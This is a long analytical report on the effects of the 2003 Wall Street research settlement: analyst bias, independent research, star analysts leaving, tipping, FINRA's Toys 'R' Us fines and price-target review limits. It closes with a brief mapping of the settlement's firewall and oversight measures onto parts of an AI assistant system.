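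These results seem to contradict Kadan and colleagues, who found that affiliation had stopped predicting optimistic ratings by 2004. But they pooled the banks and looked at share underwriting, where the sanctioned banks were very large. Those banks could have dominated the average and hidden continuing bias at smaller ones. The study's definition of affiliation could also have hidden this bias because it left out bond and merger clients.

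### Penalties, barriers or general rules

Corwin and colleagues conclude that the settlement made biased research riskier for the sanctioned banks, and that the industry rules had little effect at the others. The first conclusion is plausible because investigators had read the sanctioned banks' emails, the banks had paid large sums, and a second offense would have meant defying a court order. Their executives therefore had good reason to stop bankers from phoning analysts.

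Fear of punishment is a weaker explanation for the difference between old and new analysts, because it should have affected everyone at a bank. A veteran whose old emails had already caused trouble had more reason than most to be careful. Larocque suggests that the long-run improvement came from changes in culture, hiring or training. Veterans had long relationships with companies' managers and had learned what bankers liked, and no penalty or barrier could make them forget it. New analysts arrived after the bank had stopped paying people for winning deals.

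The same result also limits how much of the drop in bias the barriers can explain. If bankers had influenced ratings mainly through calls and meetings, blocking those contacts should have reduced bias among old and new analysts alike. Much of the bias did disappear early, and the firewall may be partly responsible. But Addendum A also required oversight committees, an outside monitor, pay based partly on accuracy, and independent ratings printed beside the bank's own. All twelve banks adopted the firewall and these other measures together, so comparing them with other banks shows only the combined effect, including that of the penalties.

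Comparing the sanctioned banks with each other could help separate the effect of the penalties from other effects. All ten original banks accepted the same conduct terms, but regulators accused only Merrill, Salomon and CSFB of fraud. If the penalties were the main reason bias fell, it should have fallen most at those three. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because there are so few banks and the worst offenders had the most room to improve.

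The persistent bias at banks outside the settlement is stronger evidence about general rules. The industry rules banned pay tied to specific deals at every bank, yet affiliated analysts outside the settlement favored clients for years, so the ban was evidently not enough by itself. This may not be a fair test of the ban, because firms did not always obey it. GAO counted five enforcement actions from 2005 to 2010 against firms outside the settlement over conflicts between research and banking. Three were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay. Five actions against sanctioned banks largely concerned disclosure. These counts are small and depend on where examiners looked, but they suggest that some unsanctioned banks had kept the incentive the rules were supposed to remove.

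Analysts who enjoyed banking work and were good at it may also have left banks with chaperones for rivals without them. Bias would then have fallen at the first group of banks and persisted at the second partly because these analysts had moved. The total harm to investors would have fallen by less than the 81 percent figure suggests.

### Secret mergers and foreign analysts

Wu, Wilson and Wu (2017), in *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*, compared American analysts with analysts in countries where the settlement had no direct effect, which avoids comparing large sanctioned banks with smaller ones. They counted analysts as affiliated if their bank had advised the rated company on a merger.

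Mergers are useful for this kind of research because a bank's interest can run in either direction, depending on whether it advises the buyer or the target and which of the two its analyst is rating. For example, a buyer paying with its own shares wants its share price to be high and the target's to be low. An analyst who is simply optimistic would have no reason to give ratings that follow the bank's interest. Kolasinski and Kothari (2004) had already used this advantage in *Investment Banking and Analyst Objectivity*.

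Wu, Wilson and Wu found that affiliated analysts' optimism in the 180 days surrounding a merger announcement fell significantly more in the United States than abroad. The evidence was mixed for the 90 days before the announcement, when the deal is usually secret. If the firewall had worked mainly by keeping analysts from learning about deals, its effect should have been clearest then. The mixed result gives that idea little support but does not refute it, because the banks' older barriers against insider trading may already have kept many analysts from learning about pending mergers, leaving the firewall little to add.

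The foreign comparison also has a weakness, because the settlement may have affected analysts outside the United States. Carapeto and Gietzmann studied Britain, where every listed company had to have a corporate broker to advise it on dealing with the stock market. These brokers usually belonged to investment banks, so an analyst could be affiliated with a company continuously and not just around an offering. Affiliated analysts in Britain were slower to downgrade and faster to upgrade than other analysts, and the gap shrank after the settlement. They explain that American banks applied the new rules to their operations worldwide, and that the British regulator endorsed the ideas behind them.

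If the settlement also changed how London analysts behaved, comparing American with foreign analysts understates its effect. But the fall in Britain could also have come from something common to both countries, such as the disgrace of optimistic research after the crash. In that case, part of the American improvement would have happened without the settlement.

### After the restrictions ended

Corwin and colleagues' data end in 2009. For most of the sanctioned banks, the duty to provide independent research ended that July, and Judge Pauley relaxed other terms in March 2010. Their results therefore describe banks that were subject to nearly all of the settlement's terms for most of the period after 2003. They do not establish whether a bank that behaved well under those terms would do so without them.

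The court order of December 2025 lets researchers run the same comparison in reverse. Banks that were never bound by the settlement can serve as the control group, since the order left their rules unchanged. If affiliation bias returns at the formerly sanctioned banks soon after they drop their firewalls, while their analysts and pay rules stay the same, the barriers were probably holding it down. If bias fell mainly because of hiring and training, it should return slowly or not at all, and researchers would need to look most closely at newly hired analysts. They will need several years of ratings and will have to account for any loosening of Rule 2241 during that time, which would change the rules for both groups.

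## Independent research and the supply of analyst coverage

The settlement restricted the banks' own analysts and also required the banks to provide customers with research from firms that had no investment banking business. This helps customers only if the outside firms give better advice than the banks' analysts and customers read it. Critics say the settlement also left investors with less research overall, because analysts lost the banking fees that had supported them.

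### Returns on independent firms' ratings

In *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) studied ratings from January 1996 to June 2003. They compared abnormal returns, roughly the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements do not explain. Shares that independent firms rated buy had abnormal returns 3.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day higher than shares that investment banks rated buy, or almost 8 percentage points over a year of about 250 trading days.

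The banks did better on negative ratings. An investor who bet against shares rated hold or sell would have gained about 4.5 percentage points a year more by following the banks than by following independent firms. A reluctance to downgrade would produce both this result and the banks' weaker performance on buy ratings. If a bank keeps failing companies at buy, they lower the return on its buys, and only the weakest companies end up at hold or sell.

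The timing supports this explanation. According to *Buying stocks?*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, the banks' buy ratings fell behind those of independent firms mainly after the Nasdaq market peaked in March 2000. The gap was especially large for companies that had recently sold shares. If independent analysts were just better at choosing shares, they should have been well ahead during the boom too. The data stop too early to show whether independent firms kept their lead after the banks reformed.

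*Independents' day?* (Clarke, Khorana and colleagues, 2011) tracks analysts from November 2000 to December 2007 and counts them as independent only if their employer never managed a share offering or advised on a merger in that period. According to GAO's summary, analysts at firms with banking business issued fewer strong buys after the reforms than before, and fewer than the independent analysts did. By this measure, the independents had become the more optimistic group. But the sanctioned banks' switch to three-step rating scales may explain part of the drop in strong buys.

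*Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior* (Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, 2010) reports that a 2006 version of Clarke's study found that the settlement had no effect on the relative bias of analysts' forecasts. This is not very surprising, because affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts had generally not been inflated before the settlement.

Independence also doesn't guarantee skill. *Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts outside investment banks made less accurate earnings forecasts than bank analysts. Their forecasts were also more optimistic than those of others covering the same companies. The non-bank group includes brokers as well as independent research firms, so some of the optimism may come from analysts whose employers depend on trading commissions.

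### Who pays an independent firm

A research firm without investment bankers still depends on revenue that can bias its analysts. A broker earns commissions when clients trade, and a buy rating can generate more trades than a sell rating because any client can act on it, while only clients who own the shares or want to bet against them can act on a sell. Fund managers who subscribe to a firm's research may own the shares it covers and can lose money on a downgrade, so an analyst who needs them to renew has a reason to soften negative opinions.

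The most direct conflict arises when a company pays for research on itself. *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior*, an opinion column in IR Impact, lists this issuer-sponsored research among the businesses that grew after the settlement. A fixed fee paid in advance keeps the analyst's income from depending on any one rating, but the company still decides whether to renew the contract. If the research firm has few other customers, losing one company could hurt it more than losing one banking client would hurt a large bank. Investors can allow for this conflict if the report discloses who paid, and a small company might otherwise get no coverage.

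### Where the $432.5 million went

Banks had to make the outside reports available by July 26, 2004. Merrill Lynch's suppliers included Morningstar, a Chicago research company, and BNY Jaywalk, according to WatersTechnology's *Banks Choose Independent Providers*. WatersTechnology's *Independence Day* reported that Jaywalk, which distributed many research firms' work on one platform, had so far won four of the ten banks. Piper Jaffray, which planned to spend $7.5 million over five years, chose five suppliers, including Morningstar and Standard & Poor's (WatersTechnology's *Settlement Firms Confirm Choices*). Morningstar eventually supplied six banks, so a customer with accounts at two of them might have received the same Morningstar report from both.

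The independent consultants who chose the suppliers also reported on the program. Their first reports covered spending up to mid-2005, by which time ten firms had spent nearly $74 million. *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*, a November 2005 blog post on Crossing Wall Street, quotes a press account of the reports.

| Bank | Spending | Use of the reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merrill Lynch | $13 million | "Extensive" in the consultant's view, with little feedback from investors |
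| CSFB | Nearly $10 million | 10,000 website hits, mostly from the bank's own brokers, and 110 retail customers in the first year |
| Goldman Sachs | $8 million | 408 website visitors in July 2004, rising to about 722 in the busiest month of 2005 |
| Lehman Brothers | Not given | Less than 1 percent of hits on the bank's website |

CSFB spent about $90,000 for each retail customer who visited the site. The number of these visitors fell further in at least one year. *Unbiased stock info may get scarcer* (Scott, 2009) cites a Wall Street Journal report that only 16 retail investors opened the reports on the bank's site in a year. But CSFB was unusually unlikely to attract many readers because, as its consultant pointed out, it had few retail clients. Merrill had far more, and its consultant thought the reports were well used.

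Morningstar's head of equity research, Catherine Odelbo, told Scott that brokers read the reports and passed them on to clients. The CSFB figures are consistent with brokers reading the reports, since brokers made most of the visits. Whether the reports reach clients depends on brokers who work for the bank and may want to make a sale. In July 2004, the Los Angeles Times article *Brokers Set to Pass Along Advice From Outsiders* asked what a broker should tell a customer when the firm's analyst loves a stock and the outside analyst hates it. The broker could meet the legal requirement just by making sure the customer got the outside report.

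A poll that Standard & Poor's commissioned in April 2005, reported by Investment Executive, suggests that independent research reached more customers than the website counts indicate. Six in ten customers of the settling firms said they got stock research from their broker, and 62 percent of those, or about 37 percent of all these customers, said it came from an independent source. But people can easily misremember where a report came from, and Standard & Poor's was selling research to the banks. In the same poll, 40 percent of investors had not heard of the settlement.

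Some customers missed the independent research reports because their bank did not tell them the reports were available. Regulators took two enforcement actions against sanctioned banks for this failure between 2005 and 2010, according to GAO. Banks also reported that they had failed to print the notices or outside ratings on account statements and trade confirmations.

In 2003, the finance scholar Andrew Metrick predicted that the program would enrich research suppliers and help nobody else. He argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* that widely available research has no real value and that small investors should buy diversified funds instead. Barber and colleagues' finding that independent firms' buy recommendations beat the banks' is useful to someone choosing between two analysts, but it doesn't refute Metrick because it doesn't prove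 that an ordinary customer should be choosing individual stocks.

Reader counts may miss one benefit. A bank analyst who knows that customers will see a rival's rating next to his own on a trade confirmation has a reason to avoid an absurd rating, even if nobody opens the rival's report. Michael Mayhew of Integrity Research Associates, which tracks research firms, told Scott that the extra voices had made the banks more objective. He may be right, but nobody can separate that effect from those of the firewall and the pay rules. The Los Angeles Times also reported that firms outside the settlement were rushing to add third-party research.

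### After the obligation ended

When the obligation to provide independent research ended in July 2009, the banks were cutting costs after the financial crisis. Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley Smith Barney said they would keep offering it. Morningstar signed new contracts with two of its six banks, worth about 10 percent of its annual revenue from the settlement (Morningstar 2010).

Morningstar could afford the loss. It had earned $5.8 million from the program in the last quarter of 2008, which suggests about $23 million a year, less than 5 percent of its total revenue. Smaller suppliers had a harder time. Posner's *Independent Analyst Research Fades* relays a 2012 Reuters report that research firms were struggling to survive. Reuters cited an Integrity Research estimate that spending on independent research that year would be 24 percent below its 2008 level. Eliot Spitzer compared the firms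 to newspapers competing against free websites, saying that people want the content but "don't want to pay for it."

The crisis makes it hard to say how much of the decline came from the end of the program. The fall in Morningstar's bank contracts is better evidence because it shows what particular buyers did once they had a choice. Most of its bank customers either did not value the research enough to pay for it or thought their clients wouldn't notice its absence. The settlement no longer required a consultant to act as an intermediary between the banks that renewed and their research suppliers, so an independent firm had a reason to worry about offending the bank.

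### Star analysts who left

The argument that the settlement reduced the supply of bank research begins with a fall in analysts' pay. At one major bank, according to its private records, median analyst pay fell from about $1.15 million in 2001 to $647,500 in 2005, adjusted for inflation. Base salaries stayed at about $175,000, so nearly all of the fall was in bonuses.

Li and colleagues asked whether the best analysts left as a result. They defined a star as an analyst whom fund managers had recently voted onto Institutional Investor magazine's annual list. An average of 5.1 percent of the stars at investment banks left sell-side research each year from 1995 to 2001, compared with 11.8 percent from 2004 to 2007. Among stars at other firms, where banking had contributed little to pay, the rate went from 12.5 to 12.4 percent.

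They then compared stars with ordinary analysts at the same kind of bank, since a bad market could have driven out both. They held constant each analyst's experience and forecast accuracy and the bank's underwriting fees, and the stars' chance of leaving still rose more. After the reforms, stars left most often in industries where companies raised the most money by selling shares. Of the quarter of stars whose industries raised the most, 13.4 percent left, compared with 9.6 percent of the bottom quarter. This pattern did not exist before the reforms.

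This is good evidence that losing banking bonuses drove some star analysts out, though busy industries also attract hedge funds, which were competing for the same people. The share of departing bank stars who joined hedge funds and other investment firms rose from 24 to 31 percent. The comparison with firms outside banking is also weaker than it looks from the percentages, because only 21 stars left those firms in the whole period, compared with 259 who left investment banks.

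The departure of these analysts was a loss to investors. Share prices moved more when a departing star changed a rating than when other analysts covering the same company did, though the difference was not statistically significant for changes in earnings forecasts. A star who joined a hedge fund could continue the same research, but only the fund and its clients would benefit.

The departures may have removed bias along with talent. Before the reforms, the stars made more optimistic forecasts than bank analysts in general and were less likely than average to be among the most accurate tenth of forecasters. The departed stars in the study include Henry Blodget. The bias that remained at sanctioned banks seems to have come from veterans, so some turnover was probably useful.

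The departure of star analysts may have made it more expensive for companies to sell shares for the first time. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* (2015), a Wharton School study, examined what happened when a star left a bank's team in a particular industry. The bank lost underwriting business in that industry, and companies that went public through it faced a higher cost of equity, the expected return investors demand before buying shares. The effect was largest for companies that were hard to value. The study attributes the higher cost of equity to worse research, which is plausible. But some investors had overpaid for new shares when research was inflated, so part of the increase may reflect more realistic prices.

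### How many companies the banks covered

In his December 2025 statement, Uyeda said it was "not a coincidence" that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. He gave no figures, but he was probably thinking of how banks pay for research. Shares in a small company trade too little for commissions to pay for an analyst. The fee from one future share offering might cover the cost, but Addendum A stopped banks from taking that possible fee into account.

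The available counts do not fit his claim well. According to Li and colleagues, investment banks covered 5,024 companies in 1995 and 6,830 in 1998. The number fell 31 percent to 4,735 by 2003, then rose gradually until the data end in 2007. So coverage began falling about four years before the first new industry rules and grew in the years just after the settlement. The number of analysts at these banks peaked at 3,536 in 2002 and was about 3,100 from 2004 to 2007, 12 percent below the peak but 40 percent above 1995.

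These totals could hide a loss of research on small companies. A bank that dropped ten small companies and picked up twelve large ones would show an increase. The counts also combine the sanctioned banks with their rivals, so they can't show whether the settlement's extra terms made a difference. Uyeda and a column in IR Impact both say that many small and medium-sized companies lost coverage as research departments shrank, but neither gives data. Li and colleagues cite work by Leslie Boni that suggests the reforms reduced coverage and quality, but this work includes a 2002 paper with Kent Womack that predates the settlement and could only anticipate its effects.

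Independent firms were unlikely to fill every gap in analyst coverage. Investment banks covered about 5,600 companies in an average year between 1995 and 2007. All other research firms and brokers together covered about 3,250, and the banks presumably covered many of those too.

### Commissions, disclosure and European payment rules

Banks would have had less to spend on analysts even without the settlement. Li and colleagues point to falling trading volumes and commission rates after the reforms, and to a decline in soft dollars, the practice of paying for research through trading commissions. The financial crisis then removed two of the sanctioned banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, and Mayhew told Scott in 2009 that many others had cut their stock research.

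Regulation Fair Disclosure, the October 2000 ban on private briefings, is a weaker explanation for the stars' departures. Fewer than 8 percent of bank stars left in 2001, the first full year under the rule, compared with 14.3 percent in 2002, when pay was first restricted. The rule could have contributed to the fall in the number of companies covered, because analysts without private access have less to offer clients, but that fall began before the rule.

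European Union rules known as MiFID II may also have contributed to any decline after 2018. From January of that year, the rules, which then applied in Britain too, required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading, a practice called unbundling. Managers who had received reports as part of their commissions now saw a price for each supplier and had a reason to drop research they rarely used, probably including reports on small companies, which few managers follow. The EU relaxed the requirement for smaller companies in 2021, and in 2024 the EU and Britain each adopted changes that let managers combine the payments again, subject to conditions. Uyeda himself identified a cause of lower supply besides the settlement when he complained that American brokers selling research to European managers faced "myriad, and sometimes conflicting" regulations.

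The data therefore support the claim that the reforms as a whole drove some of the best analysts out of banks, and give some support to the claim that newly listed companies paid more for capital. They do not support the claim that the settlement caused a long decline in coverage. The pay restrictions behind the strongest evidence also applied to banks outside the settlement and remain in Rule 2241, so ending Addendum A will not bring back the bonuses they restrict. Termination does reduce compliance costs, and it lifts the explicit ban on considering potential investment banking fees when deciding which companies to cover. If banks consider those fees as far as Rule 2241 allows, some small companies may gain an analyst because the bank hopes to sell their shares, and that analyst will have the same incentive to favor them that analysts had before the settlement.

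## Analyst surveys, trading records and later enforcement cases

Published ratings do not record the phone calls, requests and second thoughts that came before them, so researchers have questioned analysts and studied trades made just before research came out, and regulators have read firms' internal messages. An analyst can describe pressure that left no written trace, but only if he noticed it and will admit it. If someone traded on a leak, trading data can expose it even when everyone involved denies it. Investigators can find out who said what to whom, but only in the few cases they open.

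### Asking the analysts

Brown, Call and colleagues surveyed 365 analysts and held 18 follow-up interviews for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015). They asked how analysts arrive at their forecasts and ratings and what incentives they face.

These analysts valued good relationships with company managers, and a firewall inside the bank does not change that. Those managers choose which bank sells their company's shares, so an analyst who softens a report to keep a finance chief friendly also helps his firm's bankers, even if he has never met them.

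Surveys are better at confirming a problem than at ruling one out. Industry rules forbid firms to pay analysts for banking business, so an analyst who says such business affects his bonus is accusing his employer of breaking the rules. He has little reason to make this up and good reason to keep quiet. The wording of the question also matters, because an analyst who says his pay depends on the business he brings in may mean trading commissions, which the ban does not cover.

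Researchers can check some admissions against records. In *Banks' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production* (Piorkowski, 2022), a former senior analyst recalls occasionally rethinking a price target change to keep it below the size that required a committee's approval, because a review would have slowed things down. One recollection proves little, but the price targets that some banks published show the pattern this habit would produce.

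### Trades made before a rating

An investor who buys a share days before an analyst recommends it may have had a tip, or may have noticed the same things the analyst did. Researchers can't tell which from a single trade, so they estimate how much institutions normally buy and sell, and look for extra buying before ratings appear. They average over many ratings so that unrelated trades cancel out. They then check whether the extra buying is larger when the unpublished report is more valuable, because a skillful investor without a tip would not know what the report was going to say.

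Puckett, Irvine and Lipson (2004), in *Tipping*, applied this method to institutions' orders from 1996 to 2001. They studied initiations, an analyst's first rating of a company. Analysts often change an existing rating in response to company news, which could also make investors trade. An initiation usually takes days or weeks to prepare and does not depend on a particular announcement. Earlier research suggested that a firm's internal review of an initiation took about four days, so they expected any leak to show up in trading as early as five days before publication.

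Investors could profit from knowing about a favorable initiation of coverage before it was published. Earlier studies had found that share prices rose by as much as 3 to 4 percent on publication, and most of the opportunity was gone within minutes or hours.

The extra buying began about five days before a recommendation was published, and it was profitable. Institutions bought more before strong buys than before ordinary buys, and more when the analyst was a star in Institutional Investor's poll. In the published version of the study, Irvine, Lipson and Puckett (2007) report that the buying was also related to which brokerage firm was about to publish. An investor who had simply spotted a good company would have had no obvious way to know which firm was about to recommend it. The largest early buyers also cut back their purchases afterwards, as traders might if they were profiting from a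 tip, but Puckett and colleagues considered this evidence weak.

Nobody observed a tip in these data. Irvine and colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted in the later study *Analyst Tipping*, that they could "only present evidence that is consistent with tipping". Occasionally an email confirms a tip. On September 7, 1999, a Merrill analyst told an institutional client by email that he would start covering Tyco and SPX that Thursday and give both the firm's highest rating, a 1-1. The SEC alleged that he had given three clients advance notice of his ratings.

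Investors can also trade on a tip by using options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price and can produce a large gain from a small outlay. *Tipping and Option Trading* (Lung and Xu, 2014) found abnormal options trading several days before analysts initiated coverage and attributed it to leaks rather than skill.

*Analyst Tipping* adds evidence from the investor conferences that analysts host. When an analyst was about to start coverage with a sell rating and did not invite the company to present, the company's shares fell by about 0.7 percent before the rating came out. The analyst is a more likely source of the leak because the company was not presenting, but investors may also have noticed its absence and inferred that the analyst had a negative view.

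In all these cases the information went from analysts to favored clients, which a barrier between analysts and bankers is not designed to stop. Puckett and colleagues' data also end before the settlement, so cannot show whether it reduced leaks. There is less evidence about leaks from bankers to analysts. Wu, Wilson and Wu found mixed results for the 90 days before merger announcements, with no clear sign that analysts were acting on knowledge of secret deals. This is hard to interpret because an analyst who learned of a deal might respond by doing nothing, for example by putting off a downgrade.

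The settlement may even have given firms more reason to tip clients. Puckett and colleagues assume that large investors expect early access to research in return for their trading commissions, and research departments had to rely more on these commissions once the reforms cut off banking fees. In 2004, Puckett and colleagues found no rule that clearly prohibited analysts from tipping clients. An NASD rule prohibited firms from trading ahead of their own reports but did not explicitly cover trading by clients.

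In 2012, regulators fined Goldman Sachs $22 million for giving short-term stock tips to its biggest trading clients, a practice known as huddles. The practice did not require a banker's involvement, and even if the bank's published ratings were entirely honest, customers who relied on them got less information than the favored clients did. FINRA Rule 2241, which bans giving research to favored clients first, followed in 2015.

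### Ten pitches for Toys "R" Us

In April 2010, the retailer Toys "R" Us and its private equity owners invited ten banks to compete for a role in its planned initial public offering. At the company's request, each bank's analyst gave a separate presentation to the company's managers and owners on May 5. According to FINRA, the purpose was to make sure that the analysts' views, including those on valuation, matched the bankers'. Each bank understood that its analyst's performance would be a key factor in whether it won a role.

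Industry rules at the time banned analysts from soliciting banking business and banks from promising favorable research. FINRA found that all ten banks had broken both bans. Some offered favorable coverage explicitly and others implied it, for instance by having the analyst speak positively about the company and the offering. In December 2014 FINRA fined the banks a total of $43.5 million. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges.

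| Banks | Fine for each | Gave the company the valuation it asked for | Inadequate supervision of analysts' part in pitches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barclays, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan | $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| Deutsche Bank, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo | $4 million | Yes | Not found |
| Needham | $2.5 million | No | Yes |

Among the nine larger banks, those with inadequate supervisory procedures paid $1 million more. But four banks whose procedures FINRA did not fault also sent their analysts to the presentations, so adequate procedures did not prevent the violation.

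The settlement papers show how much some analysts wanted their banks to win the deal. Kell (2014), in *Ten banks fined $43.5 million over Toys 'R' Us IPO conflicts*, quotes a Citigroup analyst who had been discussing the planned pitch with bankers: "I so want the bank to get this deal!" A Barclays analyst wondered whether his "fumble" had helped to lose the business. Toys "R" Us offered all ten banks a role, but Barclays did not get a leading one and declined to take part. In 2013 the company withdrew the offering, blaming poor market conditions and a change of chief executive. No investor bought shares because of the promised research, so the case concerns only the promises.

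Unlike the selected emails from Merrill and Salomon, FINRA's findings cover ten banks competing for the same deal. All ten broke the rules, so the problem was not confined to one analyst or firm, but the findings concern only that deal. FINRA acted on a referral from the SEC, and the fines came more than four years after the presentations.

Seven of the ten banks had signed the settlement in 2003 or 2004. In March 2010, shortly before the presentations, Judge Pauley had removed the settlement's own ban on soliciting business. Each bank's fear of losing the deal to one that agreed to the company's request is a more likely explanation for their conduct than that decision, because Barclays, Wells Fargo and Needham had not been among the twelve sanctioned banks and behaved the same way.

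The company's comparison of the two sets of views also shows a gap in the firewall. A bank's analyst and bankers can end up coordinating their views without ever speaking to each other if the company tells the analyst what valuation the bankers have proposed and asks whether he agrees. Checking the bank's internal calls and emails would not reveal this. The remedy is to keep analysts away from companies that are choosing a bank, as the ban on soliciting business was supposed to do.

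FINRA regulates brokers, not the companies that hire them. It fined the banks for doing what Toys "R" Us had asked but did not fine the retailer (Chain Store Age, *Toys 'R' Us runs afoul of investor rules*, 2014). A company in the same position could therefore make the same request at little risk. The fines were also small compared with the fees from a large deal. The largest, $5 million, was about 8 percent of what Salomon earned from the AT&T share offering in 2000, though few offerings pay that much.

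### Forecasts of a future employer

Some stock analysts cover banks, so they may have to forecast the earnings of a bank where they would like to work. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) tested whether this affected their forecasts from 1999 to 2006.

The favor they looked for is a forecast that starts high and drops below the company's actual earnings just before it reports its results. The high forecast can support the share price early in the year, and the low one lets the company beat expectations, which investors reward. Suppose a bank will earn $5.00 a share. An analyst who wants to please its managers might forecast $5.30 in the spring and cut this to $4.90 before the results, so that the bank can announce that it has beaten his forecast by 10 cents.

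Horton and colleagues compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of the year for two groups of companies: banks with stock research departments, which might hire the analyst, and financial companies without such departments. Using the same analyst for both groups keeps an analyst's general optimism or pessimism from distorting the comparison. The researchers excluded analysts at the most prestigious banks from the main sample, because those analysts had less reason to want to move, and used their forecasts as a benchmark.

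The analysts' first forecasts were more optimistic for possible employers than for companies that could not hire them, and their last forecasts were more pessimistic. The desire for banking fees or commissions does not explain this pattern well, because it should have affected forecasts for both groups, which were similar in size, valuation and trading activity. Analysts whose last forecasts for possible employers were more pessimistic were more likely to move to a higher-status firm. Pessimistic last forecasts for the other companies were not linked to such moves.

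The pattern became stronger after the settlement. Horton and colleagues cite estimates that investment banks cut research spending by more than 40 percent from its 2000 level, the number of analysts by 15 to 20 percent, and analysts' pay by a third or more. With fewer good jobs, analysts had more reason to impress the banks that still offered them. Horton and colleagues had considered the opposite possibility, that analysts worried about losing their jobs would avoid biased forecasts so as not to anger clients.

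They attribute the change to the settlement, but other things also changed between 1999 and 2006, including industry rules and the stock market. Another possible explanation is that brokers closed after the settlement, so the remaining analysts faced less competition. This is less likely because the pattern also appeared at companies that had not lost analyst coverage.

If Horton and colleagues are right, the reforms reduced one kind of bias but made another worse. The second kind comes from the prospect of a job outside the analyst's firm, which nobody may have offered yet. Separating analysts from their own firm's bankers cannot remove this bias, and neither can rules on how the firm calculates their bonuses.

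Horton and colleagues cite a study finding that credit rating analysts also became more favorable to their future employers before moving to them. They also cite Lourie's 2014 study, which found that stock analysts who later took jobs at companies they had covered had given those companies higher ratings and price targets, but found no systematic bias in their earnings forecasts. The bias appeared in the opinions that are hardest to prove wrong, as it did in Lin and McNichols's study of underwriters' analysts.

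### Price targets just under 10 percent

Analysts can also avoid committee review by splitting a large change in a price target into smaller ones. The settlement required oversight committees to review "material" changes in price targets, but it did not specify how large a material change was. UBS set its limit at 10 percent and disclosed it publicly. Piorkowski gives the example of an analyst who wants to raise a target from $100 to $115. A single increase of 15 percent needs approval, but an increase to $105 followed later by one to $115 does not, because the steps are 5 and 9.5 percent.

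If analysts do this, changes should be unusually common just below 10 percent and unusually rare just above it. Piorkowski looked for such a break in about 94,000 changes made at nine sanctioned banks before and after the settlement. In the table of test statistics, a negative number means that changes are scarcer just above the limit than just below it, and a number below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

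| Bank | 2000–2002 | 2004–2006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UBS | 1.58 | −12.32 |
| The other eight banks together | 6.33 | 3.69 |
| Lehman Brothers alone | No significant drop | −9.29 |
| Morgan Stanley alone | No significant drop | −0.13, or −5.69 without changes of exactly 10 percent |

The positive numbers probably reflect a preference for round figures, because Piorkowski counted changes of exactly 10 percent as above the limit. That choice would also hide the break at Morgan Stanley if its rule required a review only for changes of more than 10 percent, because a change of exactly 10 percent would then have needed no review.

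Compared with analysts at the other sanctioned banks, UBS's analysts made about 23 percent fewer changes above 10 percent and 76 percent more changes below 10 percent. The total number of changes rose by about 31 percent, which is consistent with analysts splitting large changes into smaller ones. But UBS's analysts were already making relatively more changes in 2001, so the settlement may not explain all of the increase.

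The evidence is strongest for UBS, because its limit is public and the break appeared only after the settlement. Piorkowski inferred the limits at Lehman and Morgan Stanley from the same data that showed their analysts staying below 10 percent, so something else may have caused those breaks. The other six banks may have had no fixed limit, or one based on something other than percentage change.

An analyst who avoids the committee may just want to save time. According to a case study that Piorkowski cites, Morgan Stanley's committee often sent reports back for revision, and analysts grumbled but ended up with better reports. Even so, splitting a change in a price target makes investors wait for the analyst's full opinion. It also lets a biased analyst avoid scrutiny, since three increases of 9.5 percent raise a target by 31 percent though none reaches the limit.

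The reviews caused delays. Piorkowski examined reports that changed both an earnings forecast and a price target after a company announced its results. At the three banks with apparent limits, reports with target changes above 10 percent took about 40 percent longer to appear, relative to reports with smaller changes and to reports from the other banks. There was no clear delay after large earnings surprises, perhaps because committees worked faster when clients were waiting. The delay was concentrated among analysts who had been at their bank longer than average. Piorkowski suggests that these analysts may have been reluctant to take part in the reviews, which would fit Corwin and colleagues' finding that the remaining bias came from veterans.

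The delays seem to have brought little benefit. Price targets at all the sanctioned banks became less optimistic after the settlement, but Piorkowski found no evidence that changes large enough to need a review improved more than the rest. There was weak evidence that the earnings forecasts published with these changes became less optimistic. The committees may still have helped in ways this comparison would miss. They had to review every rating change, and analysts who knew this may have been more careful from the start. Banks without a fixed limit may also have reviewed some of their large target changes, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller.

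The independent monitors' reports might have shown which banks had a fixed limit. Piorkowski requested them from the SEC under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency refused, citing an exemption for financial institutions.

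## Where an information barrier could sit in an AI system

The settlement separated two groups of people, analysts and bankers, who have separate memories, salaries and careers and can refuse each other's requests. A company that deploys an AI assistant may use a single model both to advise its customers and to promote its sponsors' products. Whether the company could build anything like a firewall between these two roles depends on which parts of the system it can keep apart.

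### Weights, contexts, instances and training signals

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Its behavior depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers, which the developer sets through training. In one common kind of training, the model produces an answer and a person or another program scores it. An algorithm then uses this score, called a training signal, to adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

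After training, the developer usually fixes the weights and runs many copies of the model. Each running copy, called an instance, works from its own context, which is the text and data it receives for one task. A shopping assistant's context might contain the customer's question, the shop's instructions and some product pages. One instance can't read another's context unless software passes it along, but they all have the same weights.

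Suppose a bank uses two instances of the same model, one to help bankers with a secret merger and one to draft research on the target company. If the merger file is only in the bankers' instance's context, the research instance can't leak it. The bank can start a new instance without any record of earlier tasks, which it can't do with an analyst who has heard about a deal. But if the bank later trains the model on the bankers' conversations, information from them may enter the weights that both instances share.

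### What corresponds to each part of the settlement

| Settlement measure | Nearest counterpart in an AI system |
| --- | --- |
| Firewall between analysts and bankers | Keeping sponsors' names and payments out of the context |
| Ban on pay tied to banking revenue | A training signal that ignores revenue |
| Reviews of analysts and their ratings without bankers | A separate judge that scores the answers |
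| Independent research | A second answer from another developer's model |
| Independent monitor | An outside evaluator with access to the company |

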